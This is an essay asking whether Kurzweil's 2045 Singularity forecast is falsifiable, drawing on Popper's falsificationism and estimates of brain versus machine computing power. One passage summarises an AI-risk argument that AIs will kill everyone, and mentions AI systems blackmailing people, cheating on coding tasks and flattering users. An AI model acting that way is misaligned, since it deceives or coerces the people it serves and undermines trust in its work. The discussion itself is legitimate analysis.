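# Is the Singularity thesis falsifiable, and what would a failed prediction show?

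## The Singularity thesis and the origin of its date

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machine intelligence, or human intelligence enhanced by machines, so far exceeds the present human level that life afterwards no longer resembles life before. Many writers have described such a turning point, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2045, a date he derived from the falling price of computing. Here, "Singularity thesis" means the dated version of the idea, which holds that accelerating technology will, around a stated year, bring machine intelligence far above human intelligence and cause a break in human history.

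The Singularity thesis combines several claims that can come true or fail separately, and the calculation behind the 2045 date supports only some of them. The thesis is therefore harder to test than its stated year makes it seem.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician, about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation. It includes no date and no reference to intelligent machines.

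The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not use the price of computing.

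In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the two ideas together. He held that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the event, and that fast progress without it would only produce a glut of riches. Such intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks, in people closely linked to computers, or through biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend heavily on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

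By the 2000s writers were using the word for rather different things. Some meant an event lasting hours, others a period of decades. Some expected superhuman machines, others expected people to merge with machines and become superhuman themselves. The computer scientist Amnon Eden sorted through these accounts for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, and concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all the careful ones share three elements:

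- *Acceleration* is the increasingly fast growth of some quantity, although the accounts disagree about which one. Kurzweil tracks computing per dollar, Good intelligence, and others economic output.
- *Discontinuity* is a turning point past which earlier experience is no guide. The image comes from black holes, where nobody outside can see what happens beyond the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns.
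- *Superintelligence* means minds so far beyond the human range that measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

A person can accept some of these and reject the rest. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees it as one more step in a very long growth of complexity, no more important than the steps before it. Kurzweil accepts all three and expects people to merge with their machines. A world in 2045 with superhuman computers and unaltered humans would therefore fit Vinge's account well but Kurzweil's only in part.

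### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second (cps), a unit roughly comparable to the floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) that engineers use to rate AI hardware today. Price-performance is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, which for Kurzweil is $1,000. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every equal period of time, so its doubling time is constant. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty.

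Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reported this pattern for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay.

The dating argument itself appeared four years later, in the book that made the thesis famous, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It begins with the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the part of the retina that processes images, about 0.02 grams of neurons, does work that would take a computer a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Two other estimates, from models of the auditory system and the cerebellum, gave 10¹⁴ and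 10¹⁵ cps. Kurzweil rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be cautious, while noting that a detailed simulation of every neuron would need about 10¹⁹. For humanity as a whole, with the population rounded up to ten billion:

10¹⁶ cps per brain × 10¹⁰ brains = 10²⁶ cps

Next comes the supply of machines. In 2005 the world spent about $100 billion a year on computing, and Kurzweil expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000. In the early 2030s each lot should buy 10¹⁷ cps, so one year's spending buys as much computing power as all human brains have:

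10⁹ × 10¹⁷ cps = 10²⁶ cps

This is the cautious figure. Kurzweil thought that with specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet, $1,000 might buy 10²⁰ cps, which would put the year's total at 10²⁹.

For the mid-2040s the calculation holds spending at $1 trillion and changes only the price. By then $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps, a whole humanity's worth, and the year's spending buys a billion times that:

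10⁹ × 10²⁶ cps = 10³⁵ cps

Kurzweil predicts that new computers will match all human brains combined in the early 2030s, but he says that this state of computing "will not represent the Singularity". He reserves the word for 2045, when he expects computing to reach a billion times that level. If computers overtake humanity's combined brains in 2032, that will confirm an intermediate step of his argument but leave the forecast for 2045 open.

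The 2045 date also requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, while the crossing requires only steady exponential growth. A personal computer of 2005 provided a little over 10⁹ cps. Reaching 10¹⁷ by about 2032 takes 27 doublings in 27 years, or one a year. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ by 2045 takes another 30 doublings in only 13 years, or one about every five months. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil is more optimistic and expects $1,000 of computing to match a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹ cps, by 2030. Even from that higher starting point, the doubling time has to fall below eight months. In a set of questions and answers about the book, he gave the current doubling time as about a year. If it stayed there, the billionfold level would arrive in the 2050s or early 2060s.

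AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, rebuilt Kurzweil's argument in eight steps in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found no reason for the billionfold threshold in any of them. Kurzweil judges that a profound expansion of intelligence will come by the mid-2040s but not by the early 2030s. AI Impacts grants that the threshold might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. It remains unclear why machines with the capacity of all humanity would leave life largely undisturbed in the 2030s.

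The objection seems right. In the questions and answers, Kurzweil also says that the Singularity arrives when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. That would at least be a reason for choosing one moment over another, but no calculation connects it to 10³⁵ cps or to any other number. How much the choice of threshold changes the date depends on how fast computing power grows. If it doubles every five months, as on Kurzweil's steep curve, a threshold a thousand times lower is reached only about four years sooner, compared with ten years sooner if it doubles every year.

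AI Impacts also found a smaller error. The calculation compares the computers produced in one year with all living brains, when the natural comparison is with all computers in use at the time. Correcting this moves the date by at most a year if spending is level and price-performance doubles every year, because all the older machines together then have at most as much computing power as the newest year's production.

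### The four claims

Four claims are at work in this argument, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

The *trend claim* says that computing gets cheaper at an exponential or faster rate and will continue to do so. It concerns only machines and prices, so anyone can check it each year without assuming anything about brains. Kurzweil supports it with a chart and a mechanism. Each generation of tools helps engineers build the next, and when one technology reaches its limit, as the shrinking transistor eventually must, another takes over.

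To get from there to the *crossing claim*, that computers will exceed the computing power of all human brains by a stated date, Kurzweil needs two numbers that aren't in any price chart: the capacity of a brain and the world's yearly spending on computers. An error in either number changes the date of the crossing but doesn't affect the trend. If a brain's capacity is 10¹⁹ cps, for example, the total for all human brains is 10²⁹ cps, which only the most optimistic of Kurzweil's figures for the early 2030s reaches.

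The *intelligence claim* is that machines with this much computing power will also have human-level and then greater intelligence. Kurzweil never held that hardware is enough for this without the right software. In his 2005 book, he expects hardware equal to one brain to cost $1,000 by around 2020 and the matching software to take about a decade longer, hence his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, a field in which scanning resolution and the volume of data were doubling about every year. AI Impacts points out that this shows understanding growing fast in some sense, but that Kurzweil never converts the growth into years or compares it with the pace of hardware, so the argument does not establish that the software will be ready in time. The claim can also come true before the crossing if someone finds programs that match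 human thought with less computing power than all those brains represent, and Good's argument needs only one sufficiently clever machine.

The final claim, the *rupture claim*, is that all this will transform human life suddenly and beyond prediction. It gives the Singularity its name and is the hardest part to define precisely. The 2001 essay calls the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but adds that mathematically there is no rupture, because growth stays finite and only looks like a break to people with present-day minds. Kurzweil also says in the essay that people can already make meaningful statements about life afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a horizon that nobody can see past. *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006) describes the Singularity as a future period in which the pace of change alters human existence irreversibly. A period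 has no single date on which to check the claim, and none of these descriptions includes a quantity that an observer in 2045 could measure.

Von Neumann, Good and Kurzweil relied on different claims. In Ulam's report of their conversation, von Neumann linked acceleration to rupture but did not mention machine intelligence. Good's argument uses only the intelligence and rupture claims, so it would still hold if computer prices stopped falling, provided that somebody could still build the first machine. Kurzweil's date also depends on the trend and crossing claims. A failure of the trend would therefore be a much more serious problem for his 2045 date than for the general idea of an intelligence explosion.

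Nineteen years after the first book, Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He predicts that an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges who question it by text will not be able to tell it from a person, and that the Singularity will follow around 2045. He calls the word "Singularity" a metaphor and denies that rates of change will become infinite. He reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and takes this as a sign that events are on schedule.

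Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but slightly changed his description of what will happen then. In 2005 he predicted that the machine intelligence produced in that one year would be a billion times all human intelligence. Spread over ten billion people, that is a billion brains' worth each. In the 2024 book, people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and extend their minds "many millions-fold", which is perhaps a hundred to a thousand times less than the 2005 figure per person. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes an earlier remark in which Kurzweil combines the larger figure with the merger, saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI.

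The 2024 book also gives a doubling time for price-performance of about sixteen months, which agrees with the 11,200-fold gain since 2005. At that constant rate, the thirty doublings between the crossing and the billionfold level would take forty years, but Kurzweil's original calculation allows about thirteen years.

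## What it takes for a dated claim to be falsifiable

Whether a stated year makes the Singularity thesis falsifiable depends on what the thesis rules out. In a list of questions for a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich, Eden (2010) asked what the conjecture's empirical content is, and whether and how anyone can refute or corroborate it. His list began with the more basic question of what exactly the hypothesis claims.

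### What a theory forbids

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959), first published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as a criterion to separate the statements of empirical science from those of metaphysics, logic and pseudo-science. A statement is falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it.

The proposal rests on an asymmetry between proving and refuting general statements. A single black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it, because the next one may be black. Scientific laws have this general form, and Popper reads them as prohibitions, writing that "the more they prohibit the more they say". The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine.

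A claim can be falsifiable even if the observation that would refute it never occurs. *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper, 1983) gives the example of a statement that a black swan stood in front of a certain statue in a Vienna park between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. Popper points out that this statement is false, but it still makes "all swans are white" falsifiable, because it describes something that a passer-by could have seen and that the general claim rules out. "All human actions are selfish" is unfalsifiable because it rules out no observation, since a believer can suspect a hidden selfish motive behind any act of generosity.

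Falsifiability in this sense is purely a matter of logic. Popper uses "testable" for nearly the same property, but with forecasts it helps to keep that word for claims that somebody could check today. A forecast for 2045 is falsifiable now and becomes testable later. Popper requires only that a test be possible, not that scientists have tested a statement before they accept it.

Calling a claim falsified goes much further than calling it falsifiable, because it means that people have accepted observations that contradict it. Popper wants these observations to be reproducible, since a stray one may be a mistake. Increasingly precise experiments have not falsified Einstein's principle that inertial and gravitational mass are proportional. In J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, positive charge fills the whole atom. Geiger and Marsden shot alpha particles at thin gold leaf and found that about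 one in 20,000 bounced back, which persuaded Ernest Rutherford that physics needed another model. Their result did not strictly disprove Thomson's model, because a defender can always question the experiment or blame an auxiliary assumption, which is a further assumption needed to derive the prediction.

A dated prediction of the Singularity can meet the demand for reproducible observations, even though the Singularity would be a unique event. Popper says that science cannot decide whether events that are unrepeatable in principle ever occur, but his concern there is with effects that vanish before anyone else can check them. If no Singularity has happened by 2046, anyone will be able to confirm this on any day of that year or the next. Popper also counts "It will rain here tomorrow" as an empirical statement, although it concerns a single day in a single place.

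### Three sentences about the Singularity

Small differences in wording decide whether any observation could contradict a forecast. Three versions show this:

- There will be a Singularity.
- There will be a Singularity by 2045.
- There is a 60% chance of a Singularity by 2045.

No observation in 2046 or in the year 3000 could refute the undated sentence, because the event may always come later. Popper calls such statements strictly existential, meaning that they assert that something exists or happens without limiting the place or time. One instance would verify such a statement, but nobody can search all of space and time to show that there is none. One of his examples is the claim that there is a ceremony that makes the devil appear if performed exactly. If the devil doesn't appear, the believer can answer that somebody left out an essential step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia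 of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he rejected verifiability as the mark of science partly because it would let in statements such as "unicorns exist".

The statement that there will never be a Singularity is falsifiable, because a Singularity would refute it. By Popper's criterion, it therefore has a better claim to be scientific than the undated prediction that a Singularity will happen. This does not show which of them is true, or make the undated prediction meaningless, because Popper meant his criterion to distinguish empirical science from other statements, not to test for meaning.

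An existential claim can also gain testable content from the theory it belongs to. Chemists searched in vain for the element with atomic number 72 when they had little more than the claim that it existed. They found it, hafnium, after Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Similarly, "There will be a Singularity" becomes more testable when it is part of a theory about computer prices and the capacity of brains.

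Adding a deadline such as "by 2045" can make the Singularity thesis falsifiable. In a later note to his book, Popper explains that predictions that an event will happen escape refutation when the event "may be delayed beyond all bounds", but may be falsifiable once there is a bound. If no Singularity has occurred by the end of 2045, observers can refute the dated claim from 1 January 2046. Nobody can refute it directly for the next nineteen years, though it could come true on any day before the deadline.

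A forecast with an earlier deadline rules out more outcomes. A Singularity by 2030 would also be a Singularity by 2045, so the 2030 forecast fails whenever the 2045 forecast does, and also fails if the Singularity arrives between those dates. A forecast rules out less when its deadline is vague. Kurzweil expects the Singularity "around 2045", and unless he adds a margin, it is unclear whether its absence in 2046 would contradict him or whether critics would have to wait until 2050 or 2060.

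Neither outcome contradicts the 60% forecast. If the Singularity fails to arrive by 2045, the forecaster can point out that the forecast gave this a 40% chance. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that Popper's idea does not extend directly to probabilistic hypotheses. Popper admitted that this must look like a fatal blow to his view of method, since physicists use such hypotheses with great success. Suppose somebody claims a coin is fair and it then lands heads every time. In practice, anyone would drop the claim, but no finite series of tosses strictly contradicts it, because a fair coin can produce a run of heads of any length, with a probability that shrinks as the run grows but never reaches zero.

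Popper solved the problem with a rule that physicists follow. They treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis forbade them, provided that the results are reproducible. The molecules of a gas might by chance all gather in one part of their container, but no physicist could make this happen again at will, so a single report of it would not count against the theory. If physicists could reproduce a deviation, they would reject the probability estimate.

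Nobody can rerun the years up to 2045, so this rule can't test the 60% forecast in isolation. A large set of forecasts from the same person or method can take the place of repetition. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of ten independent events, and only four happen. If the percentages are right, a result this low or lower has a probability of about one in six, so it is only weak evidence against them. If only forty of a hundred such events happen, the share is the same, but the probability falls to about one in 24,000. In the spirit of Popper's rule, a reader could fairly treat these percentages as refuted.

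Such a test evaluates the forecaster's percentages as a group, so it cannot establish that the figure for the Singularity is one of the bad ones. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, which Kurzweil's predictions are not. Many of them depend on the falling price of computing and will tend to fail together if it stops falling, so a hundred of them provide far fewer than a hundred separate tests. In Bayesian reasoning, a single outcome can still raise or lower belief in a forecast without refuting it.

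### Tests at the end and tests on the way

Adding a date makes any prediction falsifiable. "Visitors from another galaxy will land by 2045" is as falsifiable as Kurzweil's forecast, and in December 2026 the deadline gives no reason to take one more seriously than the other. But unlike the claim about visitors, Kurzweil's forecast comes from a theory with other consequences, some of which people can check much sooner.

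We can test a dated claim by checking whether the event has happened by its date, or by checking an earlier consequence of the same theory. People who have to decide now whether to prepare for a Singularity can use only the earlier tests. It is also hard to tell from a missed date what went wrong. If 2045 passes without a Singularity, the cause may be that computers stopped getting cheaper, that brains have more capacity than Kurzweil assumed, or that nobody developed the necessary software. Popper observes that a false consequence may discredit only part of a theory, and that scientists can tell which part if they know which consequences depend on which assumptions. Splitting the Singularity thesis into four claims helps identify which part failed.

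Passing an early test may show little. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959), testers deduce predictions from the new theory and select those that do not follow from the current theory, especially those it contradicts. A theory that survives severe tests is "corroborated", which for Popper means only that it has held up so far. "Computers will be cheaper in 2030" follows from Kurzweil's theory but also from almost every rival to it, so its success would corroborate his theory very little. Kurzweil's requirement that the doubling time of price-performance average less than eight months between 2030 and 2045 is a much more severe test, because steady growth at anything like today's rate rules it out.

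A prediction is also easier to falsify when it allows fewer shapes of curve. Buchholz and Raidl recount Popper's argument that a straight-line law is easier to refute than a parabolic one, because the equation for a parabola includes straight lines as special cases and so fits more data. Kurzweil's price charts are a close parallel. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and growth with a shrinking doubling time bends upwards. The trend claim allows growth at "an exponential or faster rate", which covers both shapes and rules out only a slowdown. Anyone who commits to a particular doubling time, or to a particular schedule for its shrinking, runs a greater risk of being wrong and can learn more from each year's prices.

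Critics of a different forecast have objected that it offers no early tests. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work on AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs trained by methods like today's will acquire preferences alien to human ones and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone in pursuit of those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for the AI company Mechanize, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book contains no testable theory. They accept that demanding evidence from a superintelligence that already exists would be unreasonable. But they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent machines and none about earlier systems.

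Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is falsifiable in Popper's logical sense, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived. The objection concerns whether the claim can be tested before then. In reply, their online appendix lists six kinds of behaviour in present-day systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. They argue that a theory of alien drives predicts this behaviour, while the view that AIs are easy to make nice does not.

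Barnett and colleagues respond that such behaviour is all too human and therefore supports the opposite conclusion. This weakens their charge that the theory is compatible with everything, because if it were, no evidence could count against it. Their stronger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares have repeatedly declared their views compatible with new findings without having made clear predictions beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer this by naming some behaviour that their theory rules out in the next generation of models.

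### Is "Singularity" definite enough to test?

Popper says a theory must be definite enough to be severely tested, so that nobody can add a new assumption unnoticed. In his swan example, someone sees a black swan and says it cannot be a swan because swans are white by nature. Used this way, "all swans are white" no longer excludes any observation. Popper therefore asks anyone who calls a theory scientific to describe at least some observations that would count against it. For the Singularity thesis, this means describing a world in 2046 in which the Singularity has plainly not happened.

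Some critics argue that the word "singularity" is unusable on any reading. Taken literally, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value, as 1/x has none when x is zero. In physics, one equation gives infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and a simple formula for water swirling down a drain gives infinite speed over the middle of the hole. Physicists can take these infinities as a sign that the theory is incomplete, and do not expect to observe them. A literal technological singularity would probably never occur either, and exponential growth does not produce one even mathematically.

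"Singularity" may be meant as a metaphor for an enormous change at the end of a long exponential trend, but critics reply that the data do not establish such a trend. They hold that the data so far also fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. If the word has neither a literal nor a metaphorical sense, they argue, it is meaningless, and so is every prediction that contains it. They conclude that people should give up the concept.

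Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor. In 2024 he said the word captures the inability of people at their current level of intelligence to comprehend so radical a shift. The argument against a literal singularity therefore does not apply to him. The argument about curves does, but it concerns the evidence for his view and leaves the view testable. Exponential and logistic growth look similar for a time and then diverge, so later prices can show which description is wrong. His use of the word is also meaningful, since an observer in 2045 could check whether people have connected their brains to the cloud as he predicts.

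"Singularity" is definite enough to test when it means the merger of brains and computers, but not when it is a metaphor for change that nobody can comprehend. The metaphor concerns what people with present-day minds can understand, and Kurzweil adds that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt during the transition. His account would therefore fit both enhanced people who find life in 2045 intelligible and unenhanced people who find it baffling. An unenhanced person who followed everything with ease would be hard to reconcile with it, but Kurzweil gives no measure of comprehension by which to identify such a person.

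### What would contradict each claim

The table applies this to the four claims, using Kurzweil's dates where he gives them. It treats "the early 2030s" as ending with 2033 and "around 2045" as meaning by the end of 2045. Kurzweil sets neither limit, and a more generous reader would set later ones. The trend claim has no deadline, so a tester has to decide how long a slowdown must last before it counts against the claim. A decade seems long enough to rule out a temporary lull. The intelligence claim has an earlier deadline than the crossing claim because Kurzweil expects a machine to match one person before computers match all human brains together.

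| Claim | Observation that would contradict it | Earliest date for the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Trend claim | The doubling time of price-performance lengthens over a whole decade. | Now, from existing price records |
| Crossing claim | A year's new computers together provide less than 10²⁶ cps, Kurzweil's figure for all human brains. | January 2034 |
| Intelligence claim | No AI has passed Kurzweil's demanding version of the Turing test, although computers have the power that he considers sufficient. | January 2030 |
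| Rupture claim | Nobody has expanded their mind millions of times over by connecting their brain to computers. For change "beyond prediction", Kurzweil specifies no such observation. | January 2046 for the merger; no date for unpredictability |

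## Measuring computers against all human brains

To test whether computers will overtake all human brains in computing power, one needs to know how much computing power matches one brain, how much the world's machines have in total, and how fast that total is growing. Kurzweil gave his own figures in 2005, and there are now independent estimates of each quantity. Depending on which of these estimates one accepts, computers will overtake all human brains in the winter of 2026–27, in the 2030s, or not until the second half of the century.

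### The computing power of a brain

A neuron signals to other neurons by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which passes to the next cell at a junction called a synapse. The most direct way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the spikes that reach synapses each second, and to multiply by the number of arithmetic operations a computer would need to imitate the effect of one spike:

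synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike = operations per second

The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. If simulating a synapse's response to a spike takes one operation, the low ends of these ranges give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second. If it takes a hundred, the high ends give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷.

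The most thorough independent review, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), found the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the review, which was done for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. Neuroscientists have reached no consensus on any of this. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower figures than the field as a whole.

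Kurzweil's higher figure comes from the same kind of multiplication. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he estimates what it would take to simulate the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and every connection:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² transactions per second × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹ cps

The first two factors multiply to 10¹⁴ connections, which matches the low figure for synapses above. The estimates differ in the other two factors. A hundred transactions per second is at least a hundred times the average firing rate, and a thousand calculations per transaction is ten times the highest allowance in the first calculation. With one transaction per second instead of a hundred, Kurzweil's numbers would give 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range.

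Kurzweil based his dates on 10¹⁶ cps, which he considers enough for a functional simulation, one that reproduces what each brain region does without copying how its cells do it. Estimates of this kind, like Moravec's from the retina, scale up from a single region. Carlsmith gives them less weight because it is unclear how much computing would fully replicate the region's work, and the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. For the visual cortex, researchers don't even know exactly what the region does. Carlsmith takes the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher numbers, but he considers them even weaker evidence.

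Physics suggests a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than this. But a system can in principle compute reversibly, without erasing anything, and Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive. He still thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching a brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

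Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is therefore well within the range of independent estimates, ten times above its middle. How much the width of that range matters for a dated test depends on how fast computing power grows, although a spread of a factor of ten thousand looks far too wide to base one on.

### The computing power of the world's machines

The best available count is *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research institute Epoch AI estimates sales of specialised AI chips from company revenues, chip prices and analysts' reports. Epoch AI converts the different chips to H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip with twice that speed counts as two H100s.

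Epoch AI, in *Largest AI Data Center* (2026), put the AI chips in operation on 31 March 2026 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents:

20.2 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²² operations per second

At 10¹³ per brain, this equals four billion brains, or about half of humanity. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ it equals forty million, and at Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ four million. The largest single site at the time was an Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 690,000 H100-equivalents, which equals 1.4 million brains at 10¹⁵ each.

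The total is incomplete because Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from the major designers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* excludes gaming cards, chips for self-driving cars, and the ordinary processors in phones, laptops and servers. Kurzweil's claim concerns all computing, so these omissions make his crossing look later than it is. If the omitted machines had as much computing power as the counted ones, including them would bring the crossing forward by between seven and eight months at the pace of growth in 2025.

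Other features of the count inflate the total. Epoch AI uses each chip's peak speed, which real programs rarely reach, and it does not subtract retired chips. The retirements matter little, since a chip lasts perhaps three to six years and most of the total is newer than that. For most of its sales estimates, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it, which is a small uncertainty compared with the uncertainty about brains.

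The total also depends on the length of the numbers the chips use, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rough rule that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. With 16-bit numbers, the world's total in March 2026 would be about 2 × 10²² instead of 4 × 10²². Kurzweil's unit, calculations per second, doesn't specify a number of bits, so neither total is the correct one for testing his predictions. Part of the speed-up in chips came from AI developers moving from 32-bit numbers to 8 or even 4 bits. Little or no room remains for further shortening, so extrapolating a growth rate that includes this gain will overestimate future growth.

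### What exists and what a year adds

AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil counted one year's new computers instead of all those in use, and chip data show how much this matters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the stock had tripled during that year, so about 13 million were new. Epoch AI thinks that between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million were running, as some were still waiting to be installed.

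When a stock of machines grows by a factor of *g* each year and none are scrapped, the latest year's production makes up 1 − 1/*g* of the stock. If the stock triples every year, that share is two-thirds. Yearly production then reaches any given level less than five months after the stock does, so Kurzweil's shortcut makes little difference. If the stock grows by 40% a year, the share is only 29%, and the lag is almost four years. The distinction between production and stock therefore matters mainly if growth slows down.

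Sales of computing power and the total stock can also grow at different rates for a time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. The stock grew faster than sales in 2025 because it had started from a low base. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold per year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its growth will then settle at 2.5-fold per year.

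Longer records give similar figures. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and its series for all major designers shows 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures single large systems in 16-bit operations and reports that the computing power of the leading ones grows 2.5-fold a year, so number format seems to affect the level of computing power more than its growth.

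### Working out the year

If the machines' total multiplies by the same factor every year, the time until it equals the brains' total is

*t* = log(brains / machines) / log(yearly growth factor)

At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the world's 8.3 billion brains perform 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations per second, about 208 times the computers' total of 4 × 10²² in March 2026. If the computers' total triples every year, it will match that of the brains after log 208 / log 3 ≈ 4.9 years, in early 2031. The table repeats the calculation for other brain estimates and growth rates, with the population held constant.

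| Operations per second for one brain | All 8.3 billion brains | Crossing if machines triple yearly | If they grow 2.5-fold | If they grow 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 8.3 × 10²² | Late 2026 | Early 2027 | 2028 |
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough, for Carlsmith) | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 2031 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil's functional simulation) | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 2033 | 2034 | 2048 |
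| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 2035 | 2037 | 2055 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil's detailed simulation) | 8.3 × 10²⁸ | 2039 | 2042 | 2069 |
| 10²¹ (Carlsmith gives under 10% to a higher requirement) | 8.3 × 10³⁰ | 2043 | 2047 | 2083 |

On the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity, the crossing is happening about now. Higher estimates delay it only a little if growth stays fast. If computing power triples every year, a thousandfold error in the estimate moves the date by log 1,000 / log 3, or 6.3 years. If it grows by 40% a year, the same error moves the date by 20.5 years. Under rapid growth, then, a forecast that names a decade for the crossing is testable, even though nobody knows the brain's capacity to within a factor of a thousand.

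The growth rate is the weaker assumption. Epoch AI attributes the current pace mostly to increased spending. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, while AI chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Seven more years of 70% growth would take it to about $41 trillion, more than a third of current gross world product. Epoch AI concludes that computing power can't keep growing at this pace unless AI itself starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

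If spending levels off, the stock keeps growing for years, because each year's budget still buys more than the last, but its growth rate falls. If spending froze at its 2026 level and chips kept improving by 30% a year, the stock's growth would drop to about 40% a year by 2030 and continue falling towards 30%. The 40% column therefore roughly represents a world in which the investment boom ends soon, although it starts the slowdown too early and so puts the crossing somewhat too late. The fast columns become hard to believe from the mid-2030s onwards, and so do the dates for 10¹⁹ and 10²¹.

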